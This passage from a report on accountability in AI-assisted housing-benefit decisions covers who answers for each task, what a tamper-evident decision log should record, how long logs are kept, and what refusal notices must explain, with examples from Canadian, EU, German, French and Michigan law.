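| Halt the system | A | R | I | I | I | I |
| Publish the measures | A | I | R | C | – | C |

Each row has exactly one A, because when two people answer for a task, each can assume the other has checked it. The director signs for the system because he can change how the office uses it or stop it. If the council has given him a savings target, the city's chief executive should sign instead.

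Nobody may review their own decision, even if they made it while filling a different role. If the review officer stands in for an approver for ten days and handles 210 cases, someone else must take any reviews of those cases. Similarly, if the legal adviser helped an approver word a refusal, the review officer should consult a different lawyer. Software can enforce this by comparing staff ID numbers before it assigns a review.

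The approver is informed of the outcome of a review but not consulted about it. She needs to learn whether she was right, and the professionals in the European experiment complained that they never found out. But if the review officer asked her to defend the refusal, her defence would add an argument that the tenant had not seen and could not answer.

The approver halts the system without consulting anyone, because asking first may delay the halt until it is too late. The director then decides how long the halt lasts.

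An approver enters the new award so that the tenant gets her money, and the model team searches for other tenants affected by the same error. The director answers for both tasks because he can move staff if either falls behind. He also publishes the figures on how well his office corrects errors. Because he has a reason to make the office look good, the review officer compiles those figures, and an auditor from outside the office should check a sample.

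The table does not make the supplier answerable for anything. Osler's *Directive du gouvernement du Canada sur la prise de décision automatisée*, a law firm's note, explains that the department using a system must comply with the Canadian directive, even though the rules also affect its suppliers. A city is in a similar position. It can instruct its own staff through a table, but it can make demands on a supplier only through the contract, so the contract must also include every task the city expects of the supplier.

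The table has no column for the tenant. It lists the colleagues staff should inform, but the tenant, who most needs to know, appears only indirectly, as the recipient of the notice.

### A faulty version

An office could easily produce the next table, because each entry looks reasonable by itself.

| Task | Programme director | Approver | Review officer | Model team | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
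| Approve a refusal | A | A, R | – | C | – |
| Decide an internal review | – | A, R | C | – | – |
| Carry out the correction | I | I | I | – | – |
| Halt the system | I | – | – | A, R | C |

A council's model recommends refusing a tenant because of the tenant's March wages. The approver assumes that the director, who also answers for refusals, has made sure the model works, and the director assumes that the approver has read the payslips. The council gave the power to decide to the approver's post, and in many legal systems a refusal would be unlawful if she made it on the director's orders without using her own judgement. The director may wrongly think that he is entitled to tell her how to decide.

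The tenant asks for an internal review. The same approver checks the March payslip again, finds the same figure of 2,150 and confirms the refusal. The tenant then goes to a tribunal and wins. The office informs three people of the result but has made nobody responsible for paying her, and she hears nothing for weeks.

Meanwhile, the approver has noticed similar wage patterns in other files. She cannot halt the system, and the model team can do so only after consulting the supplier. If the supplier takes six working days to reply, another 252 recommended refusals will reach the approvers in that time.

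### When the model, its users or the staff change

The director approved a particular version of the model. If the supplier replaces it, someone has to decide whether his approval still holds. The Government of Canada treats a system as new if a department upgrades its analytical capabilities, applies it to a different group of clients or uses it for another service. It does not count security patches, routine maintenance or retraining that leaves the system's capabilities and functioning largely unchanged. Vought asks whether the update changes the system's impact so much that earlier evaluations, training or documentation would now mislead people. His test is more useful for the office, because even a small technical change can invalidate what an approver learned in training.

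Both tests are hard to apply from the supplier's description of the update, and a supplier that wants to avoid delay will tend to call the update maintenance. The model team can instead run both versions on the same 2,000 closed cases. Suppose the old version recommends 525 refusals and the new one 530. Even with totals this close, the new version may have added 48 refusals and dropped 43, which would change the recommendation for 91 people, or about 1,820 a year at the office's volume. If many of the 48 people newly recommended for refusal have irregular wages, the director should have the assessment updated and sign again before the new version goes live.

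The office can run this comparison only if it gets the new version in time. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive requires departments to obtain every released version of proprietary software and keep the right to test it and let outsiders audit it. A city should put the same terms in its contract and require a period of notice before any update.

When agencies share a score, an approval given for one use may not be enough for another. Suppose the city's childcare office starts to use the tenant's income score to decide on subsidies, and the score is approved only for the housing-benefit office. The score may be accurate enough to send a file to an approver but too crude to set the amount of a subsidy. The Canadian guide treats a system as new when one department gives it to another for a different service, so the second department needs its own assessment.

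Each agency may also think the other owns the score. The tenant wins her housing-benefit review, but the income figure of 2,150 stays in the shared data, and a month later she loses her childcare subsidy. The agencies can prevent this by naming one official who answers for the score and its corrections, and one in each agency who answers for that agency's decisions based on it. Whoever corrects an income figure then has to pass the correction on by a fixed deadline.

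When an approver leaves, her refusals remain valid if she had the authority when she made them. Her successor can take over the open cases on the first day if the council delegated the power to the post, but the cases must wait for a new delegation if the council delegated it to her by name. The office should close her account on the day she leaves, because a colleague who clears the backlog under her login would issue refusals in the name of someone who never saw them. A new programme director should read and sign the system's impact assessment within a month or so. Otherwise, nobody currently working in the office will have accepted the system's risks.

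### The name on the letter

Everyone in the office should be able to find out who approved a refusal, but it is harder to decide whether the tenant should see the approver's name.

A name lets the tenant check for a personal conflict. If the approver is her landlord's sister, the tenant may be the only one who notices. She can also see whether the same person decided her review. Officials may read the payslips more carefully when their own names will be on the letter. But people who have just lost their rent money are sometimes desperate, and an official with an unusual surname is easy to find online. An approver who has received threats at home may start granting claims she believes are unfounded, or leave the job.

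Instead of the approver's name, the office could print a role and staff number, such as "benefits approver 4417". If each number permanently belongs to one person, the tenant can compare the numbers on the refusal and the review decision to check whether different people made them. A reviewer, tribunal or ombudsman can ask the office for the name. Printing only "Housing benefit team" would protect staff just as well, but it would not allow the tenant to make this comparison.

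A tenant who is given a number instead of the approver's name can't spot a conflict of interest, for example that the approver is her landlord's sister. Approvers can declare their connections to local landlords in advance, and the tenant can ask the office to check a particular relationship, but both depend on the office checking properly. Using numbers still seems acceptable for front-line staff. The office should, however, name the programme director on its website, because he answers for the system as a whole and rarely for a single tenant's loss.

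### The moral crumple zone

Naming officials also risks directing blame at people who had little control over what the system did, whether or not the tenant sees the name. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares this to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human in a highly automated system often absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

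One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. Public attention centred on the pilots' mistakes, although engineers and managers had helped create the conditions for them.

An approver can be in a similar position when the model is given a case nobody planned for. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* summarises the EDPS's warning against assuming that a system will operate only under predetermined conditions. The EDPS's example is a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. If the model has never processed wages like the tenant's, the office is relying on the approver to catch an error that the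 model's designers did not foresee.

Blaming whoever signed a decision can be misleading. In the earlier example, approvers signed all 370 of the additional wrong refusals, but these happened because a manager had cut the review time. Most of the model's errors came from the best-month rule, which no approver could change.

A RACI table can correct this picture if it includes the decisions that mattered. The housing-benefit office's table lists the director as accountable for the system and the threshold, but it has no row for the time an approver gets per case. The office should add one, with the director accountable, and date every change. A tribunal or journalist who asks about the 370 refusals would then find out who shortened the reviews and when.

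The table cannot give the approver more control over the model, and it may make her position worse. Anyone who wants to blame her can point to the A next to her role in the refusal row, which is the shift of blame to front-line staff that Green warns about. She would be better protected if she could leave a case undecided when she has not had enough time for it, and record the reason, without being penalised. The delay would then appear in the director's figures, instead of a wrong refusal appearing under her staff number.

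Approvers are sometimes to blame. An approver who had 12 minutes for each file and the payslips in front of her, but approved all 21 refusals without opening the files, had enough control to do better. Elish's idea applies only where the person's control was limited, so an inquiry has to find out what the approver could see and do before it excuses or blames her.

Having someone sign for the system moves some of the responsibility to a person with more control over it. But under the American rule, the signer is someone at the lowest appropriate level, who in some agencies may be a middle manager whose superiors have already bought the software. A manager who could not realistically have refused to sign is in much the same position as the approver.

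## What the decision log must record

Judging the approver fairly requires knowing what she could see and how much time she had. The office needs to record both at the time of the decision, because her memory will be of little use later. If the review officer asks about the tenant's refusal six weeks later, the approver will have decided more than 600 other cases in the meantime.

### A record that a stranger can follow

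The decision log differs from other records that offices already keep, although a supplier may offer one of those as "the log".

Software writes a system log for engineers, which might show that the income model ran at 02:14:09, took 340 milliseconds and returned no error. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that such logs are not enough where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. In the tenant's case the software ran normally, so an engineer reading the system log would find nothing wrong.

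The case file holds the evidence, including all six payslips, so a reader may assume that the approver read them. The statement of reasons in the decision notice explains the refusal to the tenant and gives the income figure of 2,150, but it does not include the model version or the documents the approver opened.

A decision log must be accurate and complete. Someone who has never worked in the office should be able to use an entry and the documents it refers to to reconstruct what the office knew, what the approver saw and decided, what the tenant received, and when. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) sets a similar standard. A reader who has only the record and the items it cites must be able to explain the decision, tell how far anyone may rely on it, repeat the reasoning or see why that is impossible, and challenge the result.

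The log must record how far others may rely on a decision, which is easy to forget. Suppose an office refuses a tenant's claim for housing benefit in May because it counted 2,150 as her usual income. The refusal shows only how the office assessed her income for that decision, not that she hid anything. If the childcare office sees only "refused, income too high", it may treat that income as an established fact.

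A decision log covers only part of what a court or auditor might need. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) starts from English administrative law, in which judges mostly ask whether an official reached a decision properly, for example by considering the relevant facts, and seldom whether it was the best decision. They can often answer the first question without knowing how a model works inside, but they need records of the whole process. The paper therefore recommends keeping records at four stages: commissioning the system, building the model, making decisions, and investigating them afterwards. In the housing-benefit office, the director's signed assessment belongs to commissioning, the model team's test results belong to model building, and the decision log covers the individual case.

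### The fields, with one entry filled in

The table shows what the office should record and what the tenant's refusal would look like.

| Field | Purpose | The tenant's case |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Connects everything about one application | HB-2026-14382 |
| Model and rule versions | Let a reviewer run the case again | Income model 3.2; income rules of 1 April 2026; referral threshold 0.70 |
| Input snapshot | Preserves the data as the model received them | Six monthly incomes: 1,400, 1,550, 1,300, 1,450, 2,150, 1,350; copies of the payslips |
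| Output | Shows what the system proposed | 12 May, 02:14:09: score 0.81, usual income 2,150, "refuse" |
| Shown to the approver | Separates what was on her screen from what was in the file | Application and list of payslips first; recommendation at 14:07:48 |
| Times opened and decided | Show how long she had the case open | 12 May, 14:06:12 and 14:08:55 |
| Time allowed | Shows the pace the office had set | 3 minutes |
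| Approver's steps | Show which evidence she used | Opened the March payslip and the tenancy agreement; entered 2,150 as monthly income |
| Approver and authority | Identify who decided and under what power | Approver 4417, grade 7, council's scheme of delegation |
| Outcome and reason | Fix the grounds at the time of the decision | Refused: usual income of 2,150 is above the limit of 1,800; text drafted by the system, not edited |
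| Override and reason | Shows whether and why she departed from the recommendation | No override |
| Notice version | Preserves the exact letter | Refusal letter, version 5, sent 13 May |
| Appeal deadline | Shows how long the tenant had | 12 June |
| Appeal events | Show what happened to her challenge | Review requested 3 June; claim granted 24 June, usual income 1,533 |
| Correction | Shows when the refusal stopped having effect | 1 July: money in her account |

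The office adds a new entry for each event under the same case number, and nobody edits earlier entries. The office's server sets the timestamps, because an approver could mistype a time or choose a convenient one. The office can also use these timestamps to calculate how quickly it corrects wrong decisions.

A stranger could find the mistake in the tenant's case within minutes. The approver spent 163 seconds on it, opened one of the six payslips, and typed in the figure she found there. Her figure was wrong before the recommendation appeared, so she did not simply follow the model's recommendation. But she was working at the pace the office had set. The entry must record the time she was allowed, or the refusal would look like her own carelessness. Cobbe and colleagues warn that an incomplete record can point to the wrong source of a problem.

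The decision log must record what the approver actually does, because daily work tends to drift away from the written procedure. A list of the documents she opened is a closer record of this than a box confirming that she has "considered all the evidence", which only repeats what the procedure requires.

The office needs a snapshot of the inputs because data change. If the tenant sends a corrected payslip in June, or the tax authority amends a figure, a reviewer who opens the file in July will see evidence that neither the model nor the approver had. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) proposes that agencies record two fingerprints for each research grant application, one of the document as the applicant sent it and one of the cleaned-up text that the model received. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes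 if anyone alters the file. If a benefits office recorded both fingerprints and kept both versions of each document, a reviewer could check whether the software had misread a number on a payslip.

A version number is useful only if someone can still run that version, so the office needs to keep old releases, as the Government of Canada requires its departments to do. A reviewer could then replace the tenant's March wage with 1,450 and see whether the recommendation changed. This works less well with a language model, which can produce different answers to the same question, so the office also has to store the full text of the output.

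The ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's audit toolkit, asks organisations to log each time a reviewer overrides an AI decision, with the reasons. An office that logged only overrides would have no recorded explanation for refusing the tenant, because the approver agreed with the model. The guidance also asks organisations to log reviewers' actions and what they considered in reaching their final decisions. Requiring the same short entry about the income figure in every case would help meet both requests.

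### How a hash chain reveals changes

Suppose a newspaper asks the office about rushed reviews. A manager with access to the database could change the review time in the tenant's entry from 163 seconds to 763, making it look like a careful review of almost 13 minutes. A hash chain makes such a change detectable.

A hash function turns any text into a fingerprint of fixed length. The same text always gives the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, the office computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the fingerprint of the entry before it, so each fingerprint also depends on all earlier entries.

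Real hash functions are too long to work through by hand, but a toy version shows the principle. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the review time in seconds and keeps the last three digits. The first entry has no previous fingerprint, so it starts from 0.

| Entry | Review time | Calculation | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if 163 becomes 763 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another applicant | 540 | 0 × 7 + 540 = 540 | 540 | 540 |
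| The tenant | 163 | 540 × 7 + 163 = 3,943 | 943 | 543 |
| A third applicant | 305 | 943 × 7 + 305 = 6,906 | 906 | 106 |

If the manager changes only the review time, anyone who recalculates the fingerprint for the tenant's entry gets 543, which doesn't match the stored 943. He can overwrite the 943 too, but then the third applicant's fingerprint no longer matches, because it was computed from 943. To hide the change, he has to replace every later fingerprint as well.

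A computer can do that for a whole year's entries very quickly. The rewritten chain is consistent, and the only trace of the change is that it ends in 106 instead of 906. The office must therefore keep the latest fingerprint somewhere the manager cannot reach, for example by sending it to the city's auditor every evening. The auditor could later ask the office to recompute the chain and show that it still produces the number received on a given evening, and would not need to see any tenant's data.

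The outside copy also protects against deletion. If the manager removed the third applicant's entry, the two remaining entries would form a valid chain ending in 943. The auditor, who holds 906, would know something was missing.

The manager can rewrite a day's entries, which may cover 160 applications, until the office sends out that evening's fingerprint. Sending one every hour of an eight-hour day would reduce the number of applications open to alteration to about 20. Bicakci recommends a timestamp from an independent authority and a log that lets outsiders detect any later deletion or change.

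The toy calculation is easy to cheat, because adding 1,000 seconds leaves the last three digits unchanged. Nobody has published a feasible way to construct two texts with the same fingerprint for the functions offices would use in practice, such as SHA-256.

The office corrects an honest mistake by adding a new entry and keeping the old one in the log. If an approver enters the wrong document number, for example, the new entry gives the right number and points to the old entry.

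### Why an intact chain can hold false entries

A hash chain shows that nobody has changed an entry since its fingerprint left the office, but not that the entry was true when someone wrote it. If the software marks all six payslips as "opened" as soon as they load in the background, the chain will preserve that error.

Brandes took an invented record of a disputed decision, in which one of three people had disagreed, and rewrote it to make the decision look unanimous. The false record passed all four of his automated checks because they examined only the record, and a false record can look exactly like a true one. Someone can discover the falsehood only by comparing the record with another that the decision-maker did not write. The housing-benefit office could compare its log with the bank's payment file, the mailing company's dispatch list and the document server's record of which files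 it delivered.

A chain of log entries also doesn't reveal cases that were never logged. If a clerk closes a claim without logging it, the next entry links to the previous one and leaves no gap. The office can guard against this by having a separate system number every application on arrival. If that system has numbered 160 applications and the log contains 158, two are missing. The two systems should have different administrators, because a single administrator could remove a case from both.

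Making fields mandatory does little to ensure that people fill them in properly. Brandes tested a format for decision records that he had designed himself. Its standard validation accepted a record in which all 19 fields that should explain the decision were empty. He also looked at 25 real statements that online platforms had submitted to an EU database to explain why they had restricted content. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the compulsory field for the facts. In 18 of the 25, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades, so another reader might count differently. Platforms also process far more cases than a city does, but an approver with three minutes per case has a similar reason to type whatever the form will accept.

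Software can find 300 refusals that all give exactly the same reason, such as "income above limit", but it cannot determine whether that reason is adequate for a particular tenant. Someone then has to read a sample of the refusals alongside the payslips.

Bicakci's proposal for research grants would provide stronger evidence of what the model did. The model would run in a sealed area of a processor, which would sign a statement of the model, scoring criteria and input that produced the output. An agency could then not claim to have used the approved version while running another. Bicakci notes that this proves nothing about the model's quality. The signed statement also does not cover the final decision, which people make and record separately.

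The scheme has been designed but not tested, and a benefits office only partly shares the need it addresses. Grant agencies want to hide their scoring criteria so that applicants do not write for the machine, but income limits for tenants are already public. A city could probably get most of the benefit for much less money by storing old versions and sending fingerprints to an auditor.

### Reasons written afterwards

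A log with reliable times also shows whether the office had a reason when it decided or found one later. In *Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court held that courts must judge an agency's order on the grounds the agency actually relied on. In a 2020 case about the Department of Homeland Security, the Court confirmed that an agency may later elaborate on its original reasons but may not add new ones. As Brandes summarises the judgment, the rule makes agencies answer for their decisions and saves people from having to contest reasons that keep changing.

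Suppose the tenant proves in June that her March wage was exceptional, and the office replies that her savings were too high anyway. Under the American rule, the office could not defend the May refusal on that ground. If her savings do disqualify her, the office can make a new decision, with a new notice and appeal deadline. Other countries may be less strict, but a city can adopt this practice whatever its courts require. Without it, the tenant may use her only appeal to contest a reason the office no longer relies on.

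One of Brandes's checks flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision. For benefit refusals, the limit can be much shorter, because the software can hold the notice until the approver has recorded her reason.

Even a promptly recorded reason may not be the approver's own, since a language model may have written it. The tenant's entry therefore shows that the system drafted the text and that the approver did not edit it. The income figure the approver entered before seeing the recommendation is better evidence of what she thought.

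### When staff work for the log

The log also changes how approvers work. In the 1990s, Philip Agre observed that organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea and uses the term "accountability capture" for what happens when an organisation does this to produce records for regulators, auditors or its own managers.

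They illustrate it with office attendance. Employers who wanted staff back in the office counted how often each person's card opened the door. Some employees tapped in and left, so Amazon required visits of at least two hours. Similarly, an approver who knows that the log counts opened payslips can open all six and close them immediately. Her entry would look better than the one in the table, but the tenant would still be refused for the same wrong reason.

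Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems at work. Fifty-eight reported that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of the 58 thought the change was positive. Some said colleagues had become more careful. But 23 reported that employees had tried to resist or evade the records. One described people who changed large amounts of data to meet their targets before an audit and changed it back afterwards. A hash chain with an outside copy would expose this kind of fraud, but it would not expose an approver who opens payslips without reading them.

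The survey also shows that organisations readily find a second use for such records. Forty-seven per cent of respondents said their organisation used them to monitor or improve staff performance, compared with 31 per cent who mentioned legal compliance. Some described colleagues as depressed or less active, and one spoke of an "Orwellian feeling". The respondents came from an online panel, most had five years' experience or less, and they reported what they had noticed themselves. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to benefits offices, but a benefits office could easily use its records in the same way.

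If the programme director ranks approvers by speed or by documents opened, they will rush decisions or open documents without reading them. A promise never to look at an individual's entries would also protect an approver who refuses 21 tenants without opening a file. A workable rule would let him use group figures to set workloads, and look at one person's entries only when there is a complaint or a specific suspicion. The approver should be able to see her own entries and add a comment, for example that the payslip viewer was down that afternoon.

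An AI system that used the log to rate the office's approvers might itself be high-risk under the AI Act. An organisation that uses a high-risk system in the workplace must notify affected workers and their representatives, according to *Article 26*, the European Commission's official summary of the duties that come with using high-risk systems.

### Why six months is too short

The AI Act's rules on logs mainly concern the AI system itself. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and significant changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. For benefit systems, this duty starts in December 2027, like the other high-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

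The European Commission's *Article 12* lists particular log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a police database. These logs must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The Act does not require a log to name the official who refuses a housing benefit claim, so a city would record that name only if it chose to or if another law required it.

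Article 26(6) obliges organisations that use a high-risk system to keep its automatic logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose. *Article 26*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, gives the minimum as six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. The duty covers only logs under the organisation's control, which may exclude logs from a model that the supplier runs on its own servers. The supplier then has a parallel duty with the same minimum, set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The office should not rely on that duty, and can require a daily copy of the logs in the contract so that the tenant's evidence does not depend on the supplier.

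A six-month minimum retention period starting on 12 May ends on 12 November. That was long enough for the tenant, who received her money on 1 July. But if the review officer had confirmed the refusal on 24 June, and the tenant had appealed to a tribunal that could not hear her until February, an office that kept its logs only for the minimum period would have deleted the evidence three months before the hearing. The evidence would also be gone if the office reclaimed benefit a year after paying it and the tenant wanted to show what the office had known at the time.

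People who never appealed would lose even more. If the office discovered the best-month error after a year, it would have logs for only about half of the 10,000 refusals it had sent. It could search those logs for tenants with irregular wages. To check the other 5,000, it would have to reopen paper files one by one, and more likely it would not check them at all.

Counting the retention period from the end of the case makes more sense than counting from the day the software created the entry. The office would keep the full record until every appeal deadline had passed, including any extension for late appeals, and any appeal and correction were complete. An appeal should automatically suspend deletion. To find systematic errors, the office could keep a reduced record for some years longer, with the model version, income figure, outcome and case number, but without payslips. The Act's wording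 supports this, since six months is a minimum and the period has to suit the system's purpose.

In its impact assessment, the Government of Canada asks departments about procedural fairness, including audit trails, the reasons a system produces and the ways to challenge a decision. It advises them to have at hand any record of the system's recommendations or decisions, and any accompanying log or explanation. Departments complete the assessment at the beginning of the design phase and again before launch, so they should find a missing audit trail while it is still easy to add. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, at least 19 per cent of organisations had added record-keeping to systems already in use.

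### Privacy and the tenant's own entry

A log detailed enough for a stranger to reconstruct the tenant's case also contains her wages, her address, a score that could mark her as a suspect and perhaps details of a disability. Cobbe and colleagues point out that such records could cause serious harm if the wrong people obtained them, especially to people who are already vulnerable, and that they might be of interest to police or surveillance programmes. They therefore want organisations to record only what a likely reviewer needs, encrypt the log, restrict access to it and record who views it.

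The office can reduce the risk by storing references to documents instead of copying the documents into every entry. A reviewer with permission can follow the reference to the March payslip, while a technician checking response times never sees it.

Some organisations keep everything. Under the GDPR's principles, they should record no more personal data than necessary and keep it no longer than necessary, but one of Chappidi's respondents believed that the GDPR and similar rules require "endless retention" of business records.

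Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the calculation for all later ones. The office can still delete an entry's contents if it stores them separately and builds the chain only from their fingerprints. When the retention period ends, it deletes the contents and keeps the fingerprint. Someone who suspects that an entry contained "refused, 2,150" could still compute the fingerprint of that text and see whether it matches. The office can make such guessing impractical by adding a long random number to each entry before computing the fingerprint, and deleting that number with the contents.

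The tenant has the strongest claim to see the record. The GDPR entitles her to a copy of her personal data, which should include most of what the table shows. The office could replace the approver's name with a staff number, and it might withhold criteria for selecting fraud checks. A supplier's trade secrets are a weaker ground for refusing. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because the third party that owned the system claimed intellectual property in it. The applicant could have learned a good deal from a log of inputs, outputs and human steps, without the owner disclosing any code.

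Even with a right to a copy of her data, the tenant may receive it too late for her appeal. The GDPR normally gives an organisation a month to answer. If she receives her refusal on 15 May and asks for her data the same day, the answer may arrive on 15 June, three days after her deadline to appeal. It may also be forty pages of database output, which makes the one unopened group of payslips hard to spot. Cobbe and colleagues warn that too much information can hide a problem as well as too little. The office could instead generate a one-page timeline from the log for every refusal and make it available the day the letter goes out.

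## Showing reasons and the appeal route with the decision

The tenant will ask for that timeline only if she suspects a mistake, and she usually has only the decision notice to judge by. Suppose the notice states that her income is above the limit, that the office uses AI to process applications, and that its website explains how to appeal. This is all true, but it leaves out the figure she would need to dispute and her deadline of 12 June.

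A decision notice should let a person understand the outcome, see which facts decided it, spot any errors in them, and challenge the decision in time. If one of these is missing, the others may not help, since a tenant who believes a refusal is correct will ignore the appeal deadline, however clear it is. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, an article on AI and American administrative law, Caputo (2026) argues that people also need to know who is responsible, because they cannot meaningfully contest government action that they cannot understand or attribute to anyone.

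### Telling people about AI and telling them why

All 40,000 applicants receive the same notice, "We use AI to help assess applications." It is most useful before the decision, because a tenant who knows that software will read her payslips may add a note explaining an unusual one from March. After the decision, she needs reasons specific to her application.

The ICO's draft guidance makes this distinction for solely automated decisions. An organisation must explain the actual outcome, and repeating its privacy notice is not enough. For a loan, the person might need to know which data the lender used, what period the data covered and which risk factors the system identified. The organisation must also explain how to challenge the decision, but the guidance says only that it "should" do this when it gives the decision. If an office sent the appeal instructions a week later, the tenant would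 lose almost a quarter of their 30 days.

The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive requires departments to tell people how they can challenge a decision, whatever its impact level. For the least serious decisions, a department may publish a general explanation of common results. For more serious ones, it must give a plain-language explanation with each refusal.

From December 2027, Article 26(11) of the EU's AI Act will require organisations to tell people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them. An office could probably comply with a general sentence about AI. Article 86 covers the explanation, which the office must give only if the person asks. Neither article requires the office to print the appeal route.

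In France, Article L. 311-3-1 of the code on relations between the public and the administration requires an individual decision based on algorithmic processing to say so explicitly. The statement must give the purpose of the processing and tell the person that she can ask for the rules the processing follows. If she asks, the authority must explain how much the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it used and where they came from, and which parameters and weights it applied to her case. Since July 2020, a solely automated decision without this statement has been void.

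### An explanation the person can use

The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, that handing over a model's formula does not count as an explanation.

A mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness as too low. When she asked how it had reached that rating, the agency told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". Yet the information it sent suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court ordered the agency to give her a proper explanation, the city of Vienna declined to enforce the order, and the dispute went to the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

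The Court held that the GDPR gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is sufficient. The system's complexity does not remove the duty to explain. For a profile like CK's, it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

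A sentence such as "If your March wage had been 1,800 or less, the model would not have recommended refusal" would show the tenant that a single month decided her case. "If your income had been 350 lower, you would have qualified" is equally correct arithmetically, but it hides the mistake because it is based on an income of 2,150. The sentence should therefore name the month and the document.

A supplier's claim that the model is a trade secret does not by itself justify withholding information about it. The organisation must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests in that case. The Court rejected an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret.

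The ruling is of limited use to a benefits office because it concerns decisions made solely by automated means, and because CK had to ask for an explanation. The table therefore separates what people receive without asking from what they have to request.

| Rule | Without asking | On request | Decisions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK draft guidance | Reasons for this outcome; how to challenge it | Human review, normally within a month | Solely automated, with significant effects |
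| Canada's directive, 2023 text | Reasons for more serious refusals; how to challenge them | – | Federal decisions that a system makes or assists |
| AI Act, Article 26(11) | Notice that a high-risk system is in use | – | Made or assisted by Annex III systems |
| AI Act, Article 86 | – | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Based on Annex III systems, with significant effects |
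| GDPR after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | – | Procedure and principles actually applied | Solely automated, with significant effects |
| French code | Statement that an algorithm was used, and why | Rules, data and weights applied to the case | Based on algorithmic processing |

If the tenant has to request an explanation, it may arrive after her appeal deadline, as may the copy of her data. The British and Canadian approach therefore suits her better.

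### A missing instruction can add eleven months

Most of these rules do not specify what happens if an office leaves something out, but Germany's rule on appeal instructions does. Under section 58 of its Code of Administrative Court Procedure, the time limit, normally one month, starts only once the authority has told the person, in writing or electronically, which remedy she has, where to file it and by when. If the instruction is missing or wrong, she has a year.

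Suppose a German office delivers the tenant's refusal on 18 May 2026. If the letter includes a correct instruction on how to appeal, she has until 18 June to do so. If the letter omits the instruction, or gives her two weeks when the law gives her a month, she has until 18 May 2027. German courts also treat an instruction as wrong if it adds something misleading that could deter someone from appealing.

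This gives the office a reason to check its templates. At 40 refusals a day, a faulty letter used for 60 working days leaves 2,400 decisions open to challenge for a year. The office can normally limit the damage by sending a correct instruction, which starts the ordinary one-month period. The correction also helps the tenant most, because the extra time does her little good if nobody tells her about it.

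The German rule covers the appeal instruction but not the reasons. An authority that gave inadequate reasons can generally supply them later, even during a court case.

In France, people usually have two months to go to an administrative court. Under Article R. 421-5 of the Code of Administrative Justice, an authority can rely on that limit only if its notice mentioned both the limit and the available remedies. Until 2016, a faulty notice therefore left the decision open to challenge indefinitely. That year the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, ruled that a retired police officer, Mr Czabaj, was too late to challenge a pension decision more than 22 years after receiving it. It held that people must act within a reasonable time, generally one year. Germany also allows a year, but its limit is set by statute, whereas the French one comes from judges, who can allow longer in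 special circumstances.

### Michigan's automated fraud accusations

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described MiDAS as software that searched claimants' records for discrepancies, decided whether they had committed fraud, and collected money from their tax refunds and wages.

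Each accusation began with a flag, after which the system sent a questionnaire with a multiple-choice question and room for a statement. Certain answers led to a fraud finding, as did failing to reply, according to the federal appeals court's 2023 opinion (FindLaw, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*). A notice of determination followed, and the finding became final if the person did not protest within 30 days. The Detroit Free Press found in agency records that the system often lacked the information it needed because of a fault in importing data (*Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, reprinted in Government Technology).

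Many claimants never saw the questionnaires. The plaintiffs in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) alleged that the agency posted them only to claimants' online accounts, without sending a letter or email. People who had found work had no reason to log in. Teddy Broe had received benefits in 2013, and the agency ruled against him on 15 July 2014. He appealed in April 2015, explaining that the messages had gone to an account he no longer used. By then the agency was demanding more than 8,000 dollars. It took his tax refunds in May and at first rejected his appeal as late, but in November it reversed its original decision, almost 16 months after making it.

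A notice can lead someone to appeal, but the appeal also has to stop collection while it is pending. On 3 December 2014, the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed 19,910 dollars, partly for misleading it. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015, before the protest was resolved. It declared its findings void on 30 September, 301 days after making them.

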